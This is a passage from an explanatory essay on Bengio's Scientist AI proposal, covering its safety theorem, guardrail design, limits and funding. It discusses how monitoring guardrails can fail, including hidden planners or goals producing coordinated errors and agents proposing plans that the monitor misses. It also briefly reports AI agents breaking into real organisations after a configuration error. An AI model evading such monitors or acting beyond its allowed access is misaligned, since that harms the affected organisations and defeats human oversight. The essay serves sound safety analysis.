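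Small increases can also add up. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers, each just under the threshold. If the increases add, they total almost 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase from all the answers. They don't yet have a general way to choose α so that the total stays within this limit, but they suggest giving the system a fixed amount of risk to use across its answers.

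### The safety bound

The exact posterior would be a safe target if its own guarded answers stayed within A_safe. But training might produce a dangerous Predictor along the way, and developers have to stop training at some point. Theorem 5.26, the main theorem of the 2026 paper, covers every stage of training.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing all its guarded answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with constant silence. Training starts from a network with random settings. Bengio and colleagues sort all the networks it could start from into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. The theorem is

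νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor after t steps. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

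The proof takes a few lines. After training, the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the weighted average of these shares is too. Showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small is the hard part.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 risky replies. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

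They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence the figure is of little use. If one false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, led a Predictor to approve all 10,000 replies, the share of dangerous Predictors would be at least the share that held this belief. The AI-written missile programs had this problem, since a single mistake about circles made many of them fail together. According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, dangerous Predictors could likewise be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that the training penalty barely affects.

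The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training favours Predictors for being dangerous. Dangerous Predictors could become more common only if they happened to share some feature that training favours for other reasons. This argument is more convincing than the calculation about the chatbot because it rests on something developers control, but it gives no estimate of C_bad.

In practice, nobody can calculate either number. Testers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with a similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove much less. Networks drawn at random almost never predict as well as a trained one, so they would hardly ever fall in the bands that matter most.

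### Honest mistakes and the missing rewriting program

The theorem measures safety by the posterior, so it can miss harms that don't show up in the evidence. Suppose a drug damages the liver after ten years, and no trial has lasted that long. An honest Predictor could recommend the drug, and the guardrail could approve the answer. The drug would harm patients, but the Predictor might not count as dangerous, because the posterior also gave the damage a low probability.

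Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes like this one and deliberate misuse. They also exclude attacks through cleverly written questions, training data chosen to steer the result, and groups of interacting Predictors.

The program that rewrites the training data doesn't exist in finished form either. The 2026 paper says the program must mark each record as a fact or a claim, attach the source and date of every claim, and treat anything doubtful as a claim, but it gives no complete method for doing this. The distinction is easy for an advertisement but harder for a table of results in a medical journal, where the numbers may come from measurement, selective reporting or fraud. A forged measurement recorded as a fact would do more damage than a forged claim, because the Predictor would treat the measurement as something that really happened.

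### Could goals emerge anyway?

Readers who discussed *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* online doubted that the line between predictors and agents is so sharp. One pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays its top-rated moves, although the program itself has not changed. The same reader thought a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself. Several theories of the world might also fit all the data but give different answers to people's questions, and a superintelligence might choose between them without anyone noticing.

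The formal paper partly answers this. The posterior weights every theory according to the evidence, so a Predictor that matched it exactly would have no choice to make between theories. A Predictor that only approximates the posterior might still favour one theory.

A reply in the same discussion argued that agency is a matter of degree and depends on how training works. At one extreme, a developer might reward a system for a company's share price after years of rapid action, whereas present language models learn from shorter tasks. The Predictor would be near the other extreme because its training scores its answers and not the events that follow. This is a good reason to expect less agency from Scientist AI than from current methods, but it doesn't establish a probability as small as the theorem needs.

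Training might also produce a network that contains a hidden planner, even though nobody rewarded planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that the planner would have to either appear in the Explainer's statements or cause many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. But a single hidden goal could cause thousands of coordinated errors. The researchers also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which the Explainer would never reveal.

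*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system must act on the world to tell causation from correlation, and that an AI kept from doing so would lag behind its rivals. Data collected by watching often can't show what causes what. If patients who take a drug recover more often, the drug may have helped them, or doctors may have given it to healthier people. The essay's claim seems too strong, because the training data can include randomised trials that people have already run, and people can run new experiments that the system suggests, though probably more slowly than an AI that ran its own.

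### A guardrail with the same blind spots

The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the same Predictor that produces the answers. If the Predictor underestimates how often a drug damages the liver, it may recommend the drug and then give the guardrail a low estimate of the recommendation's harm. A second copy of the Predictor would repeat the error. Even a different model might repeat it, since today's most accurate models often make the same mistakes.

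Bengio and colleagues propose using wide safety margins and giving no answer when the Predictor's confidence is low. These measures do not help when its confidence is high but its answer is wrong. Lu and Bengio therefore treat Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside conventional software controls, human approval, and checks that are at least partly independent of it. In the drug example, a laboratory test on liver cells would be one of these checks.

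They also describe recent failures that an honest predictor alone wouldn't have prevented. In one, a configuration error connected Anthropic's test machines to the internet, and AI agents broke into real organisations, believing they were in a simulation. A predictor could have warned that an action was risky, but somebody still had to configure the machines correctly.

TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the AI agent it monitors. Otherwise, the agent could propose a plan whose danger the Predictor failed to detect.

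### Building an agent from a predictor

A user could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking which action would probably achieve a goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025) warns that someone might do this for military or commercial purposes.

This could happen without bad intentions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and receiving a plan that involves building an AI agent to do it. The plan might well work, so an honest Predictor would give it a high probability. The guardrail could withhold the plan only if people had included the dangers of such an agent in H and the Predictor recognised them.

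Bengio now intends to build agents. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Rob Wiblin that companies want agents and that the Predictor could be used to build one. A program would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. For a software update, for example, the Predictor could estimate the chance that it would fix a fault and the chance that it would interrupt an essential service.

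He believes that a modified training method can give such an agent the same guarantees. But the formal paper, published after the interview, leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work. It also warns that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the incentive the design is meant to remove.

Bengio doesn't expect technical work to solve the problem of misuse. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power was probably a greater danger than an accidental loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to prevent such an accident. An owner who wanted an unrestricted agent could remove the guardrail. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

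### No test of the full design yet

The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list experiments as future work, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

The 2026 paper proposes several tests. Researchers could ask a trained Predictor whether a product is safe, then whether the company would say it is, and see whether the Predictor distinguishes the two questions. They could also rephrase or translate the questions, which should not change the probabilities. To test the argument about C_bad, they could check whether features visible during training reveal which Predictors with similar losses are dangerous. If so, training might accidentally favour the dangerous ones.

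An inexpensive first experiment would be to retrain an existing language model on the rewritten data. According to TRT World, LawZero planned to start with open-source models. This could show whether the method improves honesty, but it would not test the design the theorem describes. In that design, the Predictor does not start from an existing language model, presumably because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

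Training a full system from scratch would cost much more. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that making an AI honest mainly requires a different training objective. According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero could reuse much of the existing technology but would need billions of dollars to train a model as large as the leading ones. At the time, it had raised about $35 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries provided another C$300 million in September 2026. That should pay for substantial experiments, but not for a Predictor as capable as the agents it is supposed to check.
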